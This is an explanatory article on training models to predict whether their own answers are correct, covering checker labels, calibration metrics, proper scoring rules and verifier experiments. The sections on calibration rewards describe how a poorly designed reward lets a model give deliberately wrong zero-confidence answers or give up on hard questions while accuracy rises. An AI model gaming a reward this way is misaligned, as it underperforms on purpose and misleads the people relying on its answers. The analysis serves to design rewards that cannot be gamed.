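# Training language models on the recorded outcomes of their own answers to predict success

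## How recorded answers become training labels

Researchers can check a language model's answers to many questions, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known result or running a program against its tests. Each check produces a record of the question, the answer and whether the answer was correct. Researchers use these records to train language models to estimate how likely a new answer is to be correct.

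The *answering model* produces answers, and a *checker* gives each one an *outcome label* of right or wrong. The checker may be an answer key with a matching rule, a test suite, another model or a person. A *success predictor* learns from these labels to estimate the probability that an answer or attempt is correct. It may be the answering model itself or a different model. With a usable probability, a system can decline to answer, pass the question to a stronger model, pick the best of several answers, or tell the user how doubtful an answer is.

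Two problems recur in the research. A predictor can do well just by recognising hard questions, without detecting whether a particular answer is wrong. The recorded outcomes can also be unreliable, because checkers make mistakes and because a model that trains on its own predictions may start to answer differently.

### From answers to a trained predictor

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used a version of the procedure that is easy to follow from start to finish.

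1. They put questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, to eight language models and let them respond in free text. Responses averaged 198 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and those to mathematics questions often ran past 1,000.
2. A judging model with access to the correct answers marked each response right or wrong.
3. They stored the question, the response and the verdict, with a separate store for each answering model.
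4. They trained a language model on 70% of a store, close to 10,000 examples. Each training text contained the question, the name of the answering model, its response, and a request for a one-word verdict on the response. The true verdict, "yes" or "no", came last.
5. For a new question and response they supplied the same text without the verdict. The probability that the predictor assigned to "yes" was the estimate of success.

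The test set had about 3,500 examples held out of training. The held-out questions were the same for every answering model, so no question in one model's training record could appear in another's test.

The predictor receives one yes-or-no label per answer, not a probability. It learns to produce probabilities because of the training loss. If 70 of 100 indistinguishable records are labeled "yes", the loss is lowest when the predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Scoring formulas with this property are called proper scoring rules.

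A single verdict is a noisy label, since most models generate text partly at random and may solve a question on one attempt and miss it on the next. Asking the same question repeatedly gives a *pass rate*, the share of attempts that succeed, which can be used as the label instead. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers per question from their smaller models but only five from the larger GPT-OSS-20B, because of the computation required. For a question with a true pass rate of 0.5, an estimate from five answers has a standard error of about 0.22, compared with 0.07 for 50 answers.

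The two kinds of label can also be mixed. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, gave each stored response a target halfway between its question's pass rate and its verdict. At a pass rate of 0.6, correct responses get 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, which still averages to 0.6 over the question. The target therefore reflects both the question's difficulty and whether the response was correct. Many questions were uninformative because the model solved them every time or never, and 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore drew equal numbers of responses for each target value.

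### What distinguishes the methods

The input limits what a predictor can learn. In *question-only prediction*, the predictor receives the question before any answer exists. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models this way to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They also pointed out that the model might be learning how hard the question is in general and nothing about its own knowledge, an ambiguity the method still has.

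*Answer-aware prediction* adds the proposed answer, as in the MMLU procedure above. To find out how much each part contributes, Xiao and colleagues also trained versions with the response removed and versions that received only the letter chosen. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a predictor that works on unfinished attempts, giving a probability at every point in a model's reasoning, even before the model has committed to an answer.

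The training target depends on whether the estimate is made before or after the model answers, a distinction that *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. After the model answers, the answer is either right or wrong, so the ideal estimate is 1 or 0. Before it answers, the ideal estimate is its pass rate on the question, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

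Predictors also differ in form. Kadavath and colleagues added an output head, a small extra component that turns the model's internal state into a probability. A linear probe, which is simpler still, computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while processing text. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted such probes to activations recorded after the question but before the first word of the answer. Xiao and colleagues used the probability of the word "yes", which requires access to the model's word probabilities but no new component.

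A stated percentage doesn't require such access, because the model writes its confidence in its response. Wang and colleagues tried probabilities in steps of 0.01 and 0.05, whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the words "low", "medium" and "high".

The predictor can also be a separate and much simpler program. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict a language model's success on a task without running the model. The inputs are 18 ratings of what the task demands and one rating of how hard the answer is to guess. The paper also fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter language model on the text of the tasks to make the same prediction.

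Someone must then decide what counts as success. For mathematics, Lugoloobi and colleagues used a program to extract the final answer from each response and compare it with the key. They defined success in three ways: a correct answer on one attempt without random sampling, a correct most common answer among several attempts, or at least one correct answer among several. These definitions can give very different labels for the same model and question. If a model solves a question on 30% of independent attempts, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 83% of the time. A predictor trained on one definition therefore doesn't estimate the chance of success under another.

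The last choice is whether training the predictor also changes the answers. Training a probe or a separate predictor leaves the answering model unchanged. If the answering model predicts its own success, training changes the weights that produce its answers, and careless training would teach it to imitate its recorded mistakes. Wang and colleagues avoided this by training the model's stated confidence on all stored responses, but its reasoning and answers only on the correct ones.

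In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer with a confidence *c*, the checker returns *z* (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and the reward depends on both. Wang and colleagues use *z* − (*c* − *z*)² as their standard example. A correct answer with confidence 0.9 receives 0.99, a wrong one with the same confidence receives −0.81, and a wrong one with confidence 0.1 receives −0.01. Each update changes the answers as well as the confidences, so the next batch of records comes from a slightly different model. Hindsight relabelling instead uses failed attempts by rewriting the goal to describe what the attempt achieved.

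### Measuring a predictor

Suppose a model has given 100 answers. A predictor assigns 50 of them a 0.9 probability of being right, and 45 of those are right. It assigns the other 50 a probability of 0.5, and 25 of those are right. The predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies in both groups, which is called *calibration*.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch. It is the average gap between the mean prediction and the share correct within each bin of predictions, where each bin is weighted by the number of predictions it contains. Here both gaps are zero, so the ECE is zero. With real predictors, the ECE depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while others use bins of equal width between 0 and 1.

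The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is coded 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. In the group predicted at 0.9, the 45 right answers add 0.01 each and the five wrong ones add 0.81 each, so the group adds 4.5. In the group predicted at 0.5, each of the 50 answers adds 0.25, so the group adds 12.5. The total is 17 over 100 answers, which gives a score of 0.17.

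*AUROC* measures how well the probabilities rank successes above failures, regardless of their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher score in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them, and the two tie in 850. The AUROC is therefore (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or about 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

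Two other predictors for the same 100 answers show why one measure is not enough.

| Predictions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one group, 0.5 for the other | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 for one group, 0.8 for the other | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

A predictor that always gives 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The overconfident predictor in the bottom row ranks answers as well as the one in the top row, but its Brier score is worse than the constant predictor's. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when it compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models by Brier score. Several did worse than a calibrated random baseline despite reasonable accuracy, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

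Two confidence estimates from the same model can also rank its answers about equally well but differ in calibration. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the forecasting model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.756, and a probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated confidence. The model was right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 0.93.

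A predictor can get an AUROC above 0.5 just by recognizing which questions are harder, even if it can't tell which attempts at the same question will succeed. Suppose the fifty answers scored 0.9 were all attempts at one easy question, and the fifty scored 0.5 were all attempts at one harder question. The *pooled AUROC*, calculated over all attempts, is still 0.74. The *within-task AUROC*, which compares successes and failures at the same question, is 0.5, because every attempt at a question got the same score.

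That same predictor would be perfect, though, at forecasting the pass rate. Yang and colleagues define a second Brier score that compares predictions with pass rates instead of single outcomes. On that score, the predictor gets 0 and the constant 0.7 gets 0.04. Both are 0.17 lower than the ordinary scores, and the difference comes entirely from chance variation between individual attempts.

The measure that matters depends on how the predictions are used. A system that declines doubtful questions needs a good ranking and a sensible threshold. Xiao and colleagues limited errors to 5% of the answers given, and a predictor trained on several models' records allowed 30% more coverage (the share of questions answered) than the untrained confidences of Llama3-70B. Routing sends each question to the model with the best chance of success for its price. Predicting from the question alone suits routing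 because it doesn't require paying for an answer first. Lugoloobi and colleagues used routing to match their best single model on MATH, a set of competition problems, at up to 70% lower cost. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of forecast to decide how many attempts to allow for each question.

Choosing among several answers to one question is harder, because a score based only on the question is the same for every answer. Only the ability to rank answers to the same question helps here. Reporting doubt to a user, which Kadavath and colleagues connect with training honest models, depends most on calibration, because a person who hears "90%" will take the number at face value.

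### Earlier work on predicting a system's errors

The method predates current language models. Speech recognition systems were already using *confidence estimation*, in which a second model learns from the first one's successes and errors. Gandrabur and Foster (2003) applied it to translation in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*. Their system suggested the next few words as a translator typed. They labelled 5.2 million suggestions by whether the same words appeared in the right place in an existing translation, and trained small neural networks on the labels. For the weakest of three translation models, the area under the curve, which measures how well correct suggestions are ranked above incorrect ones, rose from 0.80 to 0.87. For the other two it barely changed, and a simpler network lowered it.

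Gandrabur and Foster also separated features describing how hard a sentence was in general from those describing how hard it was for the particular model. The model-specific features were the most useful, which is early evidence on a question that research on language models has reopened. Their labels counted a good translation as wrong if it used different words. In *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (2004), Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues took up that problem for whole sentences and single words in Chinese-to-English translation. They wrote that correctness was not intuitively clear there, and they proposed several definitions.

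In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Corbière, Thome and colleagues froze a trained image classifier and attached a second network to predict its failures, so that doubtful cases could go to a human or a back-up system. The classifier had partly memorised its training images, so its record on them overstated how well it would do on new ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it was right on 95.56% of training images but only 65.96% of validation images. A predictor that learned only the success rate from the training record would give new images a 0.96 chance of success, which is about 30 points too high. The training record would also give it few failures to learn from.

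One remedy is to record answers only on material the system did not train on, but this can leave too few errors to learn from. Corbière and colleagues tried it by holding back 10% of the data. Their measure of error detection rose slightly on CIFAR-100, from 73.68% to 73.85%, and fell in the other five settings. The largest fall was on handwritten digits, from 57.34% to 33.41%. The digit classifiers were over 97% accurate even on held-out images, so a small held-out set contained very few errors. Their main method kept the training images and changed the label from right or wrong to the probability that the classifier had given the true class. Correct answers then also provide information, because those the classifier nearly got wrong receive lower labels.

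Developers already test their systems on problems kept out of training, then usually average the results. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) proposes using the individual results to train an *assessor*, a model that estimates the probability of each outcome for a given system on a given problem, and providing one with every deployed system. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) describes each row of the training data as containing the features of a problem, the features of a system, and the system's score on that problem. An assessor needs neither the system's output nor the ability to run it, so an outside auditor could build one.

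Test data is less reliably unseen for language models, because their training text may include published benchmarks and their solutions. If a model has memorised a solution, its recorded success is weak evidence that it will solve a new problem. To control for this, Lugoloobi and colleagues split their programming questions by date, according to when each model came out.

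## What the mathematics of scoring guarantees

A predictor trained only on right-or-wrong labels can still learn accurate probabilities if its training loss is a proper scoring rule. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule strictly proper if every forecast other than the true probability has a worse expected score. The two common losses, squared error and log loss, are both strictly proper.

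### From verdicts to probabilities

Take a group of recorded answers that the predictor can't tell apart, and let *p* be the share that are right. The predictor must give them all the same probability *c*. The outcome *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer contributes a squared error of (1 − *c*)² and each wrong one contributes *c*², so the average is

E[(*c* − *z*)²] = *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

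The last term is the variance of the outcome and doesn't depend on *c*. The term before it is zero only when *c* equals *p*. If 70% of the answers are right, a forecast of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.21, a forecast of 0.9 has 0.25, and a forecast of 1 has 0.30.

Some reasonable-looking losses lack this property. The average absolute error is *p* + *c*(1 − 2*p*), which keeps falling as *c* rises whenever *p* is above one half. The best forecast for answers that are right 70% of the time would therefore be 1. Training on this loss would push every probability toward 0 or 1.

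Log loss is −ln *c* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. Its average is −*p* ln *c* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *c*), and the slope with respect to *c* is −*p*/*c* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*), which is zero at *c* = *p*. The average loss at that point is the entropy of *p*, H(*p*), instead of *p*(1 − *p*). Language models normally train on log loss, so a predictor that answers "yes" or "no" needs no special loss function.

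Squared error and log loss have the same optimum but penalize confident errors very differently. A wrong answer with a forecast of 0.9999 has a squared error of almost 1 and a log loss of 9.2. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, add the two losses to train a classifier for court documents. They argue that log loss strongly corrects confident mistakes, while the bounded squared error keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating. But the sum is unbounded, so a mislabelled example can still have a very large loss.

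### What the result assumes

*p* is the success rate among answers that give the predictor the same input, so it depends on what that input includes. A predictor given only the question receives the same input for every attempt, so its ideal estimate is the question's pass rate.

A predictor that sees the answer can score better than one that sees only the question if the attempts differ in a way that predicts success. Suppose a model solves a question 70% of the time, and half its attempts include a check of the result. Attempts with the check succeed 90% of the time and those without it 50%. Predicting 0.9 and 0.5 instead of 0.7 for every attempt improves the Brier score by 0.04, which is the variance of the two success rates around their mean.

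*The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves in general that more information never worsens the expected score of the ideal forecast. The score stays the same only if the smaller information set already gives the same forecast. For log loss, *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) expresses the benefit of the inputs as mutual information, which measures how much they reduce uncertainty about the outcome. An extra input improves the expected score only by as much as it increases the mutual information.

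An ideal predictor would give an existing answer a probability of 0 or 1, because the answer is already right or wrong. But a predictor that lacks the information or computing power to check the answer can still reasonably be unsure, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out. The same applies before the answer exists if the answering model doesn't sample at random, because the question then determines the answer and the pass rate is itself 0 or 1.

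A real predictor can also fall short because it can represent only certain functions. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single input *x*. Half the cases are failures, with *x* spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are successes, with *x* spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true chance of success is 0 when *x* is below −1, 0.5 when it is between −1 and 1, and 1 when it is higher. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss reaches about 0.8 just below *x* = 1, where the true chance is 0.5. A constant forecast of 0.5 would be calibrated but would have a higher loss.

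Błasiok and colleagues also proved that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its outputs would reduce its expected loss. The overconfident predictor that gave 1.0 and 0.8 to groups of answers right 90% and 50% of the time fails this test, because replacing its outputs with 0.9 and 0.5 would lower its Brier score. They proved further that the calibration error is small if and only if smooth remappings can reduce the loss only slightly. A large neural network can represent such remappings with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that this is why ordinary training often leaves large networks well calibrated.

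The loss here is the loss on new cases. A network that has memorised a small training set may have almost no training loss and still be overconfident on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why older image classifiers were badly calibrated while language models trained on huge datasets often are not. Success predictors may be more like the image classifiers, because Xiao and colleagues had only about 10,000 examples for each answering model.

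A common remedy is to fit a simple remapping on held-out data, but that works only for data of the same kind. Antunes and colleagues fitted one on synthetic documents and tried it on requests from the public dataset MASSIVE, where it raised the log loss from 0.123 to 0.232. A checker's mistakes also shift the target, because the optimal prediction is the rate at which the checker returns "right".

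### One model that answers and states its confidence

So far, the answer was fixed and the predictor chose only a probability. A model that learns both to answer and to state its confidence can also change *p*, because it chooses which answer to give. Rewarding calibration alone can therefore favor a wrong answer over one that is probably right. With a reward of −(*c* − *z*)², the average reward for honest confidence is −*p*(1 − *p*). This is −0.16 for an answer with an 80% chance of being right, but 0, the maximum, for an answer that is certain to be wrong and is given with zero confidence.

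Damani and colleagues fix this by adding a point for correctness, which gives the reward that Wang and colleagues also use as their standard example, *z* − (*c* − *z*)². Its expected value follows from the squared-error formula:

*p* − (*c* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

Honest confidence therefore gives an expected reward of *p*², and any other confidence lowers that reward by the square of its distance from *p*. Suppose a model is choosing between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and another with a 30% chance. With honest confidence, their expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09. Claiming 90% confidence in the better answer reduces its expected reward to 0.27, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets no reward. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly, so calibration does not reduce accuracy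 at the optimum.

Squaring the chance of success changes how much the model gains from improving. Raising that chance from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, whereas raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.1 in both cases, so the combined reward gives a weaker incentive to improve on hard questions. The combined reward is also higher when a model distinguishes its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. If half its answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 50% chance, stating those figures earns an average reward of 0.53, compared with 0.49 for stating 70% every time.

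Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like squared error, but it does not work in the same combination. With correctness minus log loss, an honest model's average reward is *p* − H(*p*). Doubling the weight on squared error also causes trouble, because an honest model's average reward is then 2*p*² − *p*.

| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness minus squared error | Correctness minus twice the squared error | Correctness minus log loss |
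|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under all three rewards. With log loss, that beats an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 0.65. With doubled squared error, the threshold is 0.5. The log-loss reward for an honest attempt is lowest when the chance is about 0.27, so below that point, answers that are less likely to be right earn more.

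### Conditions for a reward that can't be gamed

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer with confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward is *pf*(*c*) + (1 − *p*)*g*(*c*). For honesty to be optimal, its slope must be zero at *c* = *p*:

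*pf*′(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*g*′(*p*) = 0.

*f* must also never fall as confidence rises, and *g* must never rise. Together, these requirements make it optimal for the model to report its confidence honestly for any given answer, but they don't ensure that it gives its best answer.

This requires that the honest reward *pf*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*g*(*p*) not fall as *p* rises. By the equation above, the terms containing *f*′ and *g*′ cancel in its derivative, leaving *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*). A better answer therefore scores higher wherever a right answer scores more than a wrong one at the same stated confidence. Since *f* never falls and *g* never rises, the difference is smallest at zero confidence, so it is enough to check that *f*(0) is at least as large as *g*(0), taking limits where a function is undefined at zero.

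The reward of Damani and colleagues only just passes, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 when given with zero confidence. If the squared-error penalty is doubled, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one still earns 0, so the reward fails. With log loss, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero, and no fixed bonus for correctness can make up for that, as Damani and colleagues had already shown. Any bounded proper scoring rule passes if the bonus is large enough.

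Log loss becomes safe if the model can't state confidences too close to zero and the penalty is small enough. Tan and colleagues let their models state whole percentages and converted these to probabilities between 1/202 and 201/202. They multiplied the log-loss term by about 0.19, so a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one at every confidence above 1/203, which covers the whole permitted range. Rounding to whole percentages does little harm, because the best available confidence is always one of the two values nearest to *p*.

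A reward that fails the test can be hard to spot in training. The incentive applies to each question separately, so a model could keep trying on easy questions and give up on hard ones. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy might even rise while this happens.

They also connect these rewards to a kind of quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering with a 75% chance of being right averages 0 points, the same as declining. Suppose the model states its confidence without knowing *t*, and its answer counts only if that confidence is at least *t*. Averaging the score over many values of *t* gives a reward that meets the conditions. Apart from constant bonuses,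 every reward that meets them has this form.

The reward of Damani and colleagues corresponds to drawing *t* with density 2(1 − *t*), so low thresholds are more common than high ones. If all thresholds are equally likely, a right answer earns *c* and a wrong one *c* + ln(1 − *c*). Honest confidence is still optimal, but overconfidence is now penalized more than equal underconfidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, claiming 90% instead of 70% lowers the average reward by 0.13, while claiming 50% lowers it by only 0.05. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, either error lowers it by 0.04. This difference could matter when training stops before reaching the optimum, and a developer who worries more about overconfidence might choose the reward with equally likely thresholds.

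The same test works when a model gives several answers to one question. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the model's confidences. With three answers, each squared error has a weight of one third. A right answer given at zero confidence therefore earns two thirds of a point more than a wrong one, so the reward passes the test.

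### Rewarding a sampled choice

A model that chooses from a fixed list can use the probability of its choice as its confidence. Antunes and colleagues describe how eve-rlcd, an open-source model by Anthony Maio, is rewarded in this case. The model samples an option, and its reward is the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the probability it gave that option. A right choice with probability 0.8 gets a reward of 0.2, and a wrong choice with probability 0.2 gets −0.2.

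Maio noted that, under a standard reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE, this reward trains the model on the Brier score. REINFORCE changes the model's parameters to make a sampled choice more likely, in proportion to its reward. Write *c*ₐ for the probability of option *a*, *z*ₐ for its outcome, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters. When the model samples option *a*, the update is (*z*ₐ − *c*ₐ)∇ln *c*ₐ. The model samples that option with probability *c*ₐ, and *c*ₐ∇ln *c*ₐ equals ∇*c*ₐ, so the average update is

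Σ(*z*ₐ − *c*ₐ)∇*c*ₐ = −½∇Σ(*c*ₐ − *z*ₐ)².

The sum on the right is the Brier score over all the options. So the average update moves the model in the direction that reduces the Brier score, and is half the size of that score's gradient.

Suppose the first of two options is right 80% of the time. If the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the average reward is 0.2 for choosing it and −0.2 for choosing the other. Training raises the first probability until it reaches 0.8, where both average rewards are zero. With a reward for correctness alone, the averages would be 0.8 and 0.2, and training would keep raising the first probability toward 1. If the calibrated model continues to sample its answers, it will be right only 68% of the time. Always choosing the more probable option brings that back to 80%.

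Antunes and colleagues recommend this kind of reward when only the outcome of the chosen option is known. For example, sending a court document to one department reveals whether that department was the right one, but if it wasn't, the correct department remains unknown. If the correct option is already known, training directly on the Brier score reaches the same optimum without the noise from sampling. The identity doesn't carry over easily to free text, because a model can word the same answer in many ways, and the probability of one wording is not the probability that the answer is right.

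### The information in the inputs

A predictor that sees only the question and gives exact pass rates, and one that also sees the answer and catches individual errors, can both be optimal for their own inputs under the same proper loss. The gap between their scores depends on how much information the answer contains about its own correctness and how much of that information the second predictor can use, so the mathematics doesn't determine the size of the gap.

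Reading the answer may fail to improve the prediction for at least two reasons. A wrong date for an obscure event may look the same as the right one, so only a predictor with separate information about the event could detect the error. A flawed proof contains its error, but the predictor may be too weak to find it. The answering model's activations might also carry information that never appears in its text, and another model might encode facts that the answering model lacks. To tell these cases apart, researchers need experiments that change the predictor or its inputs while keeping the recorded outcomes the same.

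## Supervised experiments: predicting success before and after answering

Supervised experiments test whether what a predictor learned carries over to graded answers it was not trained on, and sometimes to a different kind of task.

### Predicting from the question alone

Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) predictors in 2022, and later work still follows much of their design. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the labels together gave the question's pass rate. An output head made the prediction at the last token of the question, and training updated the whole model along with the head. Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early tests.

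A pass rate measures success, which isn't always the same as knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will succeed about three-quarters of the time if it picks at random. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to Owain Evans.

They trained their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, first on trivia alone and then on four tasks together: trivia, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. The training data never included GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For these scores, they counted a question as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right.

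| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia predictor ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, but its Brier score on arithmetic was worse because its probabilities were too low. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get.

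Training on all four tasks fixed most of this, but left GSM8K as the only one of the five rows that still measures transfer. AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 to 0.752, and calibration improved, although the predictor went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The GSM8K Brier scores overstate the predictor's skill, because the model failed most of the problems and a low prediction usually scored well. Transfer generally improved with model size.

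The predictions also responded to information that the training questions never contained. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The prediction rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Relevant articles raised the average prediction on trivia questions, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

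Hints had a similar effect on GSM8K. The more of a correct solution the model saw, the higher the prediction usually was. Incorrect solutions partly misled the predictor but led to lower predictions than correct ones. Solutions to unrelated problems lowered the prediction. So the predictor does more than memorise an error rate for each topic. But a question that comes with its answer is easy for any model, so these tests don't show that the predictor has learned anything specific to its own model.

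### Choosing among finished solutions

A predictor that reads answers can help choose among them. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and used it to train such predictors, which they called verifiers. They fine-tuned a model from the GPT-3 family on the 7,500 training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, which gave about 750,000 labelled solutions. They then trained a second model of the same size to predict the labels, while continuing to train it on the text of solutions.

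For a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the highest-scoring one. With 6 billion parameters each, the pair slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. But the verifier did not help when the training set was small. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that it memorised the correct answers before it learned anything more general about correct reasoning.

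The verifier made a prediction after every token of a solution, which eventually worked better than making a single prediction at the end, because the single prediction overfitted sooner. Training used squared error, and log loss gave about the same results.

Question difficulty can't explain the improvement, because it is the same for all 100 solutions to a problem. The verifier must have used differences between those solutions to predict which ones were successful.

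Those differences may be fairly superficial. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, and even verifiers much smaller than the solver were effective. Cobbe and colleagues take this as a sign that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking the solution thoroughly. Performance also fell once the verifier had more than about 400 solutions to choose from. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among the few top-ranked solutions worked better than using only the highest-ranked one.

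*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) extends STaR, an earlier method in which a model repeatedly trains on its own correct solutions and discards the wrong ones. V-STaR also uses the wrong ones, to help train a verifier. In each of three rounds, the model wrote 16 solutions per problem. The correct solutions went into the training data for the next solver, and all the solutions, correct and incorrect, went into the verifier's training data.

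They trained their verifier with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. DPO trains a model to make the preferred text more likely relative to the other, measured against a fixed reference model. The loss for a pair depends only on the difference between the two solutions' scores, so anything that shifts both scores equally, such as the problem's difficulty, cancels out.

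This makes the verifier suited to choosing among solutions, but its score is now the likelihood of the solution's text rather than a probability of success. A user can't read the score as, say, a 70% chance that the answer is right.

With Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, V-STaR improved accuracy over earlier self-improvement and verification methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. Some of this improvement comes from extra computation, because the verifier chose from 64 solutions while the methods without a verifier answered once. Majority voting over the same number of solutions is a fairer comparison. V-STaR clearly beat it on GSM8K, though the gap began to narrow with more than 64 solutions. Hosseini and colleagues also found that collecting solutions over three rounds worked better than collecting the same number in one round.

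The improvement carried over from GSM8K to 150 of the easiest problems in MATH, and from one set of short Python tasks to another. Both transfers are modest, since the subject and kind of solution stay the same.

### Estimating the probability that an answer is right

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) used about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets to compare three ways of predicting the probability that an answer is correct. Each predictor read the question and the proposed answer. The first was a small neural network that used the model's activations and left the model unchanged. The second trained such a network together with low-rank adapters (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that change those activations. The third used the same kind of adapters but asked the model in words whether the answer was correct,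 and used the probability of "yes" as the prediction.

For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the small network alone beat untrained methods. When the model had to write its own answer, good results required the adapters, and asking in words helped further. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000, and the benefit of more data shrank after about 5,000.

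Training on graded answers can also push the model away from what it originally learned. Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's word probabilities on the answer text. Across six models, the penalty reduced the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, while the AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716.

They then tried the predictors on 62 easy programming problems, although the training data contained no code.

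| Answering model | Problems solved | AUROC before and after training | ECE before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 0.569 → 0.800 | 41.0% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.662 → 0.851 | 70.2% → 21.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.471 → 0.702 | 52.7% → 56.1% |

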